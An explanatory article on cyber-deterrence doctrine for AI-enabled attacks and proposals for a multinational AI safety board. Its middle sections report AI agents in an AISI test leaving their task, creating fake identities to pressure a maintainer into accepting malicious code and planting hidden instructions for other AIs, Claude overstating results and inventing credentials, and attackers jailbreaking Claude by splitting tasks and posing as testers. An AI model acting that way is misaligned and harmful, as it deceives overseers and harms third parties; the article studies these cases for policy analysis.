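# Cyber-deterrence doctrine for AI-enabled attacks and the idea of a multinational AI safety board

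## What cyber deterrence and an AI safety board are

Cyber deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack computer systems by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Governments took the idea from older military strategy, and in 2025 and 2026 they had to adapt it to AI-enabled attacks, in which an AI system does work that would otherwise need a skilled person. A multinational AI safety board, one suggested addition to their defences, would be a standing body of several states that investigates AI incidents, tests models, issues warnings or convenes governments. No such board is known to be operating, and past uses of the name refer to something smaller.

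### Punishment, denial and early disruption

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye argued that comparing cyber deterrence to nuclear deterrence is misleading. Nuclear deterrence aims at total prevention, while much hostile activity on networks is closer to crime, which states try to deter but never expect to abolish.

Deterrence by punishment relies on a credible threat to retaliate after an attack. A government can respond to an intrusion by non-cyber means, such as indictments, sanctions or, in principle, armed force. But it has to know whom to punish. Attribution means establishing which machines, people and state were behind an attack, and saying so. It is slow, and first impressions can be wrong. After thieves took 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but in 2015 the US Justice Department identified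 a criminal gang.

Deterrence by denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, or its effects short-lived. It doesn't require attribution, because a well-defended network hinders any intruder. It includes using up the attacker's time and money and building resilience, the capacity to recover. Nye's examples of resilience range from expensive (stockpiling spare generators and transformers for the power grid) to cheap (teaching sailors to navigate by the stars in case satellite positioning fails). But the military or intelligence agency of a major power will get through most defences some of the time.

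Early disruption means operating against an attacker's infrastructure before or during an attack. Forms of it in US doctrine include "defend forward" and "persistent engagement". Charles Moore, then deputy commander of US Cyber Command, described defending forward as "getting into the space of our adversaries" and persistent engagement as staying in constant contact with them (Vergun, 2021, *'Persistent Engagement' Strategy Paying Dividends, Cybercom General Says*).

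Whether persistent engagement counts as deterrence is debatable, since an attacker who loses a server has not necessarily changed their mind about attacking. Nye argued in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* that it both stops particular attacks and reinforces deterrence by raising adversaries' costs. The victim can hardly tell these two effects apart, because an attacker who has given up looks much the same from outside as one who is busy rebuilding.

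*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), a short document the White House released in March, includes all three routes. In it, the administration promised to "impose consequences" on attackers, to deny them initial access and recover quickly from incidents, and to "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach our networks".

### Doctrine, capability and practice

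Doctrine is a state's published account of when and how it will use its cyber and other powers. Capability is what the state's operators could do if ordered, and practice is what they have done. An adversary deciding whether to attack has reason to consider all three, and they often conflict.

The United States was the standard example. Libicki (2018), in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, judged its arsenal impressive based on Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and Edward Snowden's leaks. Yet as of 2018 the country had never openly retaliated with a cyberattack. It had not taken credit for Stuxnet either, though a government that wanted others to fear a repeat might have done so. Other states were more willing to retaliate. By Libicki's account, Iran almost certainly responded to Stuxnet by flooding the websites of US banks with traffic. China used a similar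 weapon, the "Great Cannon", against the code-sharing site GitHub, which had given people inside China a way to read the New York Times.

The US has since become more open about its offensive cyber capabilities. Deterrence has been part of US cyber strategies since 2003, according to *Doubling Down* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, but at first it amounted to naming and shaming. It became more forceful in 2018, when a presidential memorandum authorised offensive operations. Earlier administrations still said little about what their operators could do, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*. In the 2026 strategy, the White House boasts of these capabilities, citing the strike on Iran's nuclear infrastructure and the capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela.

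Those two cases are good evidence of capability but weaker evidence about retaliation, because in both the cyber operators were supporting a military operation, not responding to a cyberattack. A third example in the strategy, the destruction of online scammers' networks and the seizure of $15 billion, is closer to punishment for something done online. The strategy also sets no response threshold, the level of harm at which a given response becomes available.

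### The attacker's calculation

A short inequality shows how the routes fit together. An attack is worth making if

$$sB - C - arL > 0$$

where

- $s$ is the chance that the attack succeeds,
- $B$ is the gain if it does,
- $C$ is the cost of mounting it,
- $a$ is the chance that the victim correctly attributes it,
- $r$ is the chance that the victim then responds, and
- $L$ is the loss that the response inflicts.

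Denial lowers $s$ or raises $C$. Punishment works through $a$, $r$ and $L$. Early disruption mostly raises $C$, since the attacker has to rebuild, and it may lower $s$ too.

The inequality combines parts of existing models. The $sB - C$ part comes from *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), where attacking a defended target is worthwhile only if the benefit, multiplied by the chance of getting past the defence, exceeds the cost. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) includes a model of an adversary facing a coalition that may retaliate, in which a punished attacker loses the gain as well as incurring the penalty. That seems wrong for many network attacks. A thief who has copied a database still has the copy after sanctions are imposed, so in the inequality here the attacker keeps $B$. The factor $a$ reflects the standard point that the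 expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the probability of correct attribution, which Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) start from in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*.

The following example uses the invented values $B = 100$, $a = 0.5$, $r = 0.4$ and $L = 120$ throughout.

| Case | Expected gain, $sB$ | Cost, $C$ | Expected penalty, $arL$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
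| Skilled people do the work | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 10 | 24 | −4: deterred |
| AI cuts the cost | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 2 | 24 | +4: attack pays |
| AI cuts the cost, defence improves | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 2 | 24 | −6: deterred |

The attack costs less in the second row than in the first, while the victim is unchanged, so a threat that was just sufficient to deter the attack no longer is. The defender in the third row restores deterrence by stopping more attacks. A more credible threat would also restore it, since raising $r$ from 0.4 to 0.47 brings the result in the second row just below zero.

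The example assumes that the victim is as likely to punish a failed attack as a successful one. If the victim retaliates only after a successful attack, the sum becomes $s(B - arL) - C$, and the attack in the first row is worth +12.8 even without AI. This matters because no government could respond to every failed attack. Nye cites figures in which the Pentagon alone reported more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day, most of them trivial.

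Cheap attacks also weaken deterrence by punishment most when there are many of them. Suppose an attacker targets ten separate victims under the conditions of the third row and faces only one act of retaliation for all ten attacks. Each attempt is worth 20 − 2 = 18 before any penalty, so the total is 180 − 24 = +156. A single attempt is a net loss, but two already produce a gain (36 − 24 = +12). If all ten attempts target one prize that can be won only once, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.89, and the total is still about +45.

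Ten attacks leave more traces than one and make a government angrier, but even with $a$ and $r$ both at 1, the penalty is 120, against gains of 180. With $a$ and $r$ unchanged, $L$ would have to exceed 900 for the penalty to exceed the gains. Baliga and colleagues point to a related literature on crime waves, in which more crime strains the police and so makes further crime more attractive.

Denial holds up better because it applies to each attempt separately. If $sB$ is less than $C$, no number of attempts makes the attack worthwhile. But the defender has to block a large share of attempts, and that share rises as attacks get cheaper. Under the condition in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, it must be greater than $1 - C/B$. If $B$ is 100, that is 90% when $C$ is 10 and 98% when $C$ is 2.

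A government also can't change one variable without affecting the others. Libicki argued that each hostile act has a range of reprisals large enough to hurt and small enough to be believable. If a government threatens more than that, the attacker stops believing the threat. For example, if a government raises $L$ from 120 to 600 and the attacker concludes that $r$ has dropped from 0.4 to 0.05, the expected penalty falls from 24 to 15.

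The chance of attribution is also hard to determine, because it depends on what other attackers do. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less, so the others attack more too, in effect hiding behind the most notorious attacker. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence did this in 2018, when it attacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

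Defence can also change the kind of attack without preventing it. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model in which AI draws attackers towards complex campaigns that touch many parts of a network. A defender who connects the signals from those parts can make such campaigns too risky, so attackers switch to simpler, less potent methods. They still do not abandon the target when the prize is very large, as it is for a state targeting important infrastructure.

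The inequality fits some cases poorly because every letter in it stands for a belief of the attacker, and beliefs can be badly wrong. Libicki suspected a systematic bias, because leaders inclined to aggression tend to be optimistic about confrontation, and an optimist can easily dismiss a cyber reprisal, whose effects are so hard to predict. The attacker may also not have a single set of beliefs. In Nye's example, Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may see the same risk quite differently.

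Some attackers have little to lose. A criminal gang may own nothing that a foreign government can find, and Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, worried less about China than about "renegade lower-tier nation-states". For such attackers, $L$ is close to zero, which leaves $sB - C$ and raises the third row of the table from −6 to +18. Denial still works on them, but punishment mostly does not.

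Spying is a separate problem because states do it themselves and tolerate much of it from others. The US government accepted espionage for political and military purposes but objected to theft for commercial advantage. In May 2014 it indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing intellectual property, and in the summer of 2015 it signalled that it might impose sanctions. That September President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support such theft. Nye thought the threat had changed China's declared policy, but noted that sceptics saw some of the theft continue. So $r$ depends partly on which intrusions a government chooses to object to.

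Finally, Nye argues that entanglement and norms can deter attacks without the threat of retaliation. Entanglement means that an attack would also harm the attacker's own interests. For example, a Chinese attack on the US power grid would damage an economy that China trades with. Norms deter attackers who would damage their reputation by violating them. Neither is likely to deter North Korea, which trades little and has little reputation to protect.

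### What "AI safety board" has meant

The best-known body with this name was the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which the US Department of Homeland Security set up in 2024. Its members included chief executives of leading technology companies and public officials such as Bruce Harrell, then mayor of Seattle. The Northwest Asian Weekly described their task as advising the federal government on protecting critical services from "AI-related disruptions". The board could make recommendations but had no authority over anyone's AI models.

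It ended with the change of president on 20 January 2025, when the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed all members of the department's advisory committees. A letter of protest that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published nine days later called the move "brash and shortsighted". Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that the dismissals also emptied the Cyber Safety Review Board in the middle of an investigation.

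The AI board had been without members for a few weeks when the Department of Homeland Security abolished it and seven other committees, effective 7 March 2025, in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The department cited an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy and said that termination was in its own best interest, but it did not assess the board's work. A ministry can abolish its own advisory board whenever it wants, which is one argument for founding a board on an agreement among several states, though governments can leave agreements too.

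The campaign group ControlAI proposes something much stronger. In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated proposal written after the 2024 Seoul AI summit, the group asks countries to turn their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study advanced models, into independent regulators. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 computing operations. Large data centres and companies building applications on a licensed model would also need licences.

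An "AI Safety Board" would head this regulator. It would define the thresholds and capabilities that trigger the licensing rules, with advice from a scientific group, and it could order the shutdown of a model or an application. One of the regulator's prohibitions, directly relevant to cyberattacks, would bar developers from building systems that can escape their designated environment or reach outside networks. ControlAI wants decisions to follow global safety standards, but each board would belong to one country.

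So neither board is multinational. The department's board was a national advisory committee, and ControlAI's would be part of a national regulator. Proposals from 2026 do call for an international body, but they differ on what it should do, and it is easier to judge the possible jobs one at a time. There are four:

- Investigation: finding out what happened in an AI incident, and why. A trusted investigator might raise $a$, the chance of correct attribution, and what it learned could help other defenders lower $s$.
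- Testing: measuring what a model can do, including how much of an intrusion it can carry out without a skilled person. This would tell governments how far $C$ has fallen, ideally before attackers find out.
- Warning: telling governments and network operators about a dangerous capability or an attack in progress, so that they have time to lower $s$.
- Convening: bringing governments together to compare evidence and agree on a response. If several of them act jointly, $r$ and $L$ may both rise.

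A board could do all four without the power to shut down a model. But it would need access to companies' models and victims' evidence to accomplish much, and states and companies guard both closely.

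## Which cyberattacks count as AI-enabled

Discussions of AI-enabled attacks tend to mix up four situations. It matters which one a government means, because deterrence is possible only when there is someone to deter.

| Case | Who decides what happens | Whom a threat could deter |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted attack | A person chooses the target and directs each step, with AI helping | That person |
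| Agent-run attack | A person chooses the target, and an AI agent chooses most of the steps | That person |
| Unintended attack | An AI agent does something that nobody asked for | No attacker, though perhaps a careless operator or developer |
| Attack on an AI system | Any attacker, with or without AI of their own | That attacker |

Doctrine writers usually use "AI-enabled" to mean assisted and agent-run attacks. For example, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. That judgment applies only to attacks by hostile actors, so it leaves out unintended attacks.

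The Paris Peace Forum, which brings together governments, companies and civil society, instead sorts attacks by how much a human directs the AI. Its July 2026 white paper, *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace*, distinguishes assistive, agentic and fully autonomous use. This scale is useful, but it leaves out intent. A fully autonomous agent could run an entire intrusion and still do exactly what its owner wanted, and threatening the owner would then make as much sense as it does when a human directs the attack.

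### Assisted and agent-run attacks

Most observed cases involve assistance or early forms of agent use. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a study of 832 malicious accounts. According to the news site HODL FM, 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to help develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between systems inside a network, which previously required considerable technical knowledge.

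Such help can still save an attacker a lot of work. According to Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*, researchers at the cybersecurity firm Check Point found that a single developer had used a commercial AI coding tool to write VoidLink, a toolkit for controlling infected computers, in under a week. They had first thought that its roughly 88,000 lines of code took a team several months. North Korean operatives use AI to invent false identities and win remote jobs at Western technology firms. CSIS argued in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* that AI narrows the gap between average and elite operators, so that more people can do what only a few could before.

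The best-documented agent-run attack is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of breaches.

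Human operators chose the targets. A framework built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then split each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms running defensive tests. The operators stepped in mainly to approve an escalation, such as exploiting a flaw or using stolen credentials, and to decide what data to take.

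Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it didn't define a unit of tactical work, so the number is hard to interpret. It also gave two examples with working times. In one, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, the AI worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share of the working time was therefore roughly 1% to 14%. But people had also built the framework, and they still decided whom to attack and what to steal, which are the decisions that matter most for blame.

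Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs for testing security, but the coordination and pace were new, with several operations per second at the peak. A handful of breaches from 30 targets is a modest success rate, but an attacker who spends only minutes of human time on each step can tolerate many failures.

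Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, but published no evidence for the attribution. Its account is more persuasive on how the attack worked, because it was well placed to see how the attackers used Claude. However, outsiders can't check most of what it saw. Anthropic also sells Claude to defenders, and it used the case to argue that they need such tools.

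Other companies have since described similar operations. In July 2026 Check Point found that attackers had used AI at every stage of a cyberattack, from choosing targets to stealing data. Its researchers had watched criminal groups breach government agencies with AI as "the primary operator rather than a background assistant". The evidence in Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers* (2026) includes intrusions in which AI generated thousands of commands across dozens of sessions with little human direction.

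"Every stage" means that for each stage, AI had done some of the work in at least one attack, not that AI had carried out all the stages of a single attack alone. A Check Point executive told the news site Nextgov/FCW that the shift did not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking, according to the Defense One article.

The agents have also become faster and easier to obtain. In the second quarter of 2026, a suspected criminal used an AI coding chatbot to build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours, according to Google threat analysts cited in Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Researchers said in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that cost, restricted access and a lack of reasons to change tactics had held criminals back, but that these barriers were starting to fall by July. By December attackers had adopted ready-made AI attack frameworks,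 according to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), so they no longer had to build their own as GTG-1002 did.

### Attacks that nobody intended

The clearest example of an unintended attack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory that tests advanced models. In July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks, AISI ran seven models on them a total of 122 times and asked the agents to solve a security challenge. In 10 of those runs, an agent instead took action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

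In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that several cases had come close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on someone being alert.

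The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, while the 17 by Mythos 5 came from nine of its 43 runs. That share, about one in five, should not be read as a general rate of misbehaviour. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others the agent went outside the task even though it had everything it needed to solve it properly.

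Nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, but deception was one of the ways they found to pursue their task. AISI could not establish how far they believed the scenario was fictional. That uncertainty hardly matters for deterrence, because there was no adversary for a government to deter, and a penalty could only make laboratories more careful.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work about two months later with tighter controls. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it described the incident as one of several across the sector. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) took July's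 incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as a sign of how much further AI could move from helping hackers to acting as the operator.

### Attacks on AI systems

In these attacks, the AI system is the target. Google's analysts reported that criminals were targeting companies' own AI infrastructure, and the Paris Peace Forum lists tampering with the components of AI systems among current threats. The attacker need not use AI. Someone who uses a stolen password to take a model's files has committed an ordinary intrusion, and existing doctrine covers it as well as it covers any other theft. The theft is unusual because the stolen model could make the thief's next attack cheaper.

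The cases can overlap. The July incident was both an unintended attack and an attack on AI systems, because an agent planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. The 2025 spies also deceived an AI system, Claude, but only to reach their 30 targets.

### What laboratory tests measure

Tests of AI systems can give governments earlier notice than threat reports, which describe what attackers have already done. The test results have changed very quickly. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans, as TechInformed reported. Two months later a model completed such a sequence without humans in a simulation.

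That model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the evidence is in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute first gave the model self-contained puzzles in which it had to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute then tested it on a "cyber range", a simulated network that the model has to take over step by step. The range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

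AISI published later results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports the run counts for December.

| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
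| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The December result is the most important. The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route into it, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. That is a very small value for $C$, the cost of mounting an attack in the previous section's inequality.

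The tests provide much less evidence about $s$, the chance of success against a real target. No security team was watching Zero Energy, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In the earlier ranges, the model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The samples are also small. A model with a 78% chance of success in each run would still succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

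AISI also disabled the models' safeguards, so a member of the public using the same models would face restrictions that the testers did not. But that protection applies only to models that a company controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal parameters, and run it without the developer's monitoring. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months on AISI's cyber tests, and by July 2026 AISI had found a smaller gap.

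AISI tracks the trend by estimating the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the limit was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute calculated that this limit was doubling every eight months, which implies nearly a threefold increase per year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies nearly a sixfold increase. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

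By then, the method was already nearing the limit of what it could measure. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them. It had also timed human experts on just over a third of its full set of tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The doubling time is therefore approximate, though the direction of the trend is clear.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. They pointed out, as the research group Epoch AI noted, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release caused no catastrophe. This is a fair argument against treating test scores as forecasts of damage, but a weaker one against the scores themselves, since attackers need time, access and a motive to use a new capability. Old reassurances are also of little use here, because the Five Eyes, the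 intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*).

### Why counting AI-enabled attacks is difficult

Nobody knows how many real attacks use AI. The Paris Peace Forum says this is because different companies see different parts of an attack. AI developers see what people ask their models to do but rarely learn whether a break-in followed. Network security firms see the traffic, and firms that protect individual devices see the damage, but neither can usually tell whether AI was involved. There is also no agreed standard for calling an incident AI-related.

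In most of Check Point's cases, the attacker's mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring revealed AI's role, rather than anything the victim had installed. A careful attacker using an open-weight model might therefore never appear in the statistics, so counts of AI-enabled attacks could easily be too low.

Counts of AI-enabled attacks can also be far too high. The best-known example is *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security. It examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and concluded that attackers using AI were behind roughly 80% of the attacks recorded in 2024. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and other specialists were similarly scathing. MIT took the paper down in the autumn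 of 2025 and said it was being revised, and the 80% figure should not be treated as reliable.

Even with better evidence about the groups, the method would have been wrong, because it classified attacks by who carried them out rather than by whether each attack used AI. If a gang once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, the method would count every later attack by that gang as AI-enabled.

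A small error rate is enough to distort a count when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose that agents run 50 out of 1,000 attacks, and that an analyst correctly flags 90% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. The analyst reports 45 + 95 = 140 agent-run attacks, nearly three times the true number, and two thirds of them are false alarms. (These numbers are invented.)

The white paper cites industry data showing that AI-enabled operations by hostile groups rose by about 89% in 2025, and takes this as evidence that misuse has reached an industrial scale. But without an agreed standard for what counts as AI-enabled, part of any such rise may come from analysts looking harder or applying the label more generously. The white paper argues more convincingly that the frequency of AI use matters less than how much capability AI adds and what harm results. INTERPOL's contribution to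 it takes the same view and describes AI as speeding up existing criminal markets, especially scams, phishing and ransomware.

In September 2026 Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This counts against the idea that AI had already transformed most crime, though it doesn't refute the laboratory results, which concern what models can do.

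Inflated figures can lead policymakers to overestimate or underestimate AI's importance, though they support neither conclusion. A minister who believes that AI drives 80% of ransomware may spend money on detecting AI when ordinary security updates would stop more attacks. Another might reason that AI can't matter much if it is already nearly everywhere and the number of attacks has barely changed.

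### Hard cases

A phishing email polished by a chatbot is the most common borderline case. The attack is AI-enabled if the chatbot replaced skilled work, such as translation for a sender who doesn't speak the victim's language, but not if the sender could have written the email just as well alone. The distinction matters because language barriers used to keep some criminals from targeting some victims.

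It would still be odd for a government to treat that email like the 2025 espionage campaign. AI companies handle a similar problem in their safety policies by asking how much a model adds. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that Amazon's threshold refers to "material uplift" beyond what other public tools provide. OpenAI's "high" level covers models that automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A polished email would meet neither standard. Jackson and colleagues find many of these thresholds poorly tied to evidence, but the principle is sound, and the "AI-enabled" label should depend on how much difference AI made rather than on whether someone used it.

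Another 2025 case is hard to classify as either AI-assisted or agent-run. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, with demands of up to $500,000. Jackson and colleagues describe the attacker as supplying preferences and a cover story, then watching the system work. Anthropic, which discovered the case, wrote that humans "remained very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions may be accurate for different parts of the month. In practice, the classification depends on whether the attacker or the AI chose the next step most of the time, and determining that requires detailed logs.

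If an attacker's own AI finds the flaw used in a break-in, the attack is AI-enabled even if a person does everything afterwards, because finding an unknown flaw is skilled work. The attack should not count as AI-enabled if a defender's AI found the flaw and a criminal read the public notice, then broke into a company that had not yet installed the patch. The AI's discovery led to the notice, but the attacker got no other help from AI. The victim's problem is slow patching, and it would have been the same if a person had found the flaw.

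## Threatened retaliation in current state doctrine

Western governments currently threaten much the same retaliation whether or not an attack counts as AI-enabled. The US, NATO and the EU all restated their positions in 2026, months after Anthropic described the espionage campaign run through Claude, but none announced a separate response for attacks that AI carries out.

### The US strategy of March 2026

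Most of the threats in the White House strategy are in the first of its six pillars, "Shape Adversary Behavior". The administration promises to use its full range of defensive and offensive cyber operations, wear down adversaries' capabilities, and deny criminals their infrastructure, money and safe havens. It also wants to give private companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". Elsewhere, it threatens to sanction foreign hacking companies and expose espionage publicly.

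The sentence that drew the most attention comes before the pillars: "We will not confine our responses to the 'cyber' realm." RSIS read this as going beyond the usual sanctions, possibly to military strikes, even pre-emptive ones. CSIS welcomed it because US strength lies in non-cyber tools. In an exchange limited to cyberattacks, the US would be at a disadvantage because some of its adversaries are willing to attack hospitals and water systems and it is not.

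The administration's strategy sets no response threshold, though it describes many kinds of harm, from attacks on senior citizens and small businesses to the disruption of banks and water treatment.

The strategy mentions AI several times, but only as a technology to use, protect or compete over. The administration wants AI tools to defend federal networks and "deter intrusions at scale", and AI agents for both defence and disruption. It objects to foreign AI platforms that censor or spy on their users. The strategy doesn't discuss attacks carried out with AI, although adversaries can use the same tools to make their campaigns faster and larger. Ferren criticised this omission in *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats That Matter Most*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations.

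The strategy is also very short, with about five pages of text compared with almost 40 in the Biden administration's 2023 strategy. In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful* (2026), James Lewis did not consider brevity a fault in itself, since earlier governments had been too fond of writing long strategies and too slow to carry them out. But he criticized the document for not making any agency responsible for the actions it calls for. The strategy's content is less novel than its tone, since each of its six pillars mirrors earlier government policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026).

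Neither China nor Russia appears by name, and Iran appears only as the target of a past US operation. China's absence is strange because the US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment called it the "most active and persistent cyber threat" to American networks. CSIS suspected that the White House had deliberately left China out before meetings between Trump and Xi. The omission preserves room to negotiate but weakens the threat a little, because an unnamed government can decide that the warning is meant for someone else.

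Two related documents identify whom the government is acting against, which the strategy mostly doesn't. The administration released an executive order on cybercrime alongside the strategy, calling for trade penalties against countries that harbour cybercriminals. In August it issued a memorandum that will allow vetted US companies to conduct specified surveillance of foreign criminal organisations, with written government approval for each operation (Baldoni 2026, *Fighting AI with AI*).

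### NATO's undefined threshold

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, the allies treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. They decide case by case whether a cyberattack qualifies. In 2021 they added that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities might, in certain circumstances" amount to an armed attack, according to Digital Watch's *Cyberattacks now can invoke Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty*. A Defense One commentary (2021) described this as a welcome step from judging single attacks towards judging whole campaigns.

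NATO has deliberately never published how severe a cyberattack must be for it to act. "The key to the policy is that there is no set bar," the NATO official David van Weel told The Christian Science Monitor in *With Russian hackers in mind, NATO takes hard look at cyber strategy*. He argued that the uncertainty deters attackers, since one who knew the bar could stay just below it.

The allies have restated their position twice since then in response to Russian operations. In July 2025 they promised to "counter, constrain, and contest" such activity (NATO, 2025). On 13 July 2026 NATO declared itself ready to use its "full range of capabilities" and to respond "at a time and in a manner of our choosing" (NATO, 2026). The allies also said they had strengthened the framework for using cyber effects in NATO's own operations. They did not mention AI or a threshold.

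Their leaders said even less about cyberattacks five days earlier. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) describes "cyber assets" as merely complementing nuclear, conventional and missile defence forces, and AI as something the allies are adopting. This probably reflects a shorter format more than a change of policy. According to Dublin City University's *Don’t Look Back in Ankara*, the declaration has six clauses, compared with nearly forty in the 2024 declaration. The Ankara text does not withdraw the 2021 wording.

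NATO officials are blunter in speeches. Radmila Shekerinska, the deputy secretary general, told a conference in Munich in early 2026 that the allies must "be able to strike back" and make attacks riskier for Russia and China. According to The Record's *NATO must impose costs on Russia, China over cyber and hybrid attacks*, she mentioned coordinated attacks on Poland's energy infrastructure in December 2025. They failed but could have cut supplies to key parts of Polish society. Her speech shows what some people in NATO want, but it doesn't bind the 32 member governments.

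### European sanctions

The EU responds to less serious attacks, and its responses are milder. Its cyber diplomacy toolbox allows the EU and its member states to use any of their common foreign policy measures, including public statements, formal diplomatic protests and sanctions. The sanctions can apply to anyone responsible for an attack or attempted attack that threatens the EU or a member state from outside, and to anyone who finances or supports one. The EU freezes the assets of those it sanctions and imposes travel bans on individuals. The toolbox also covers persistent, low-level activity, as the European External Action Service (EEAS) explains in *Cybersecurity*.

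On 13 July 2026 the EU adopted its largest package of cyber sanctions so far, against nine people and four organisations. The targets included intelligence officers, criminals, politically motivated hackers and companies that had helped them. The EU also publicly blamed the 16th Centre of Russia's security service, the FSB, for espionage and for sabotage of critical infrastructure. According to the EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), this was the first time the EU and the UK had adopted cyber sanctions in parallel.

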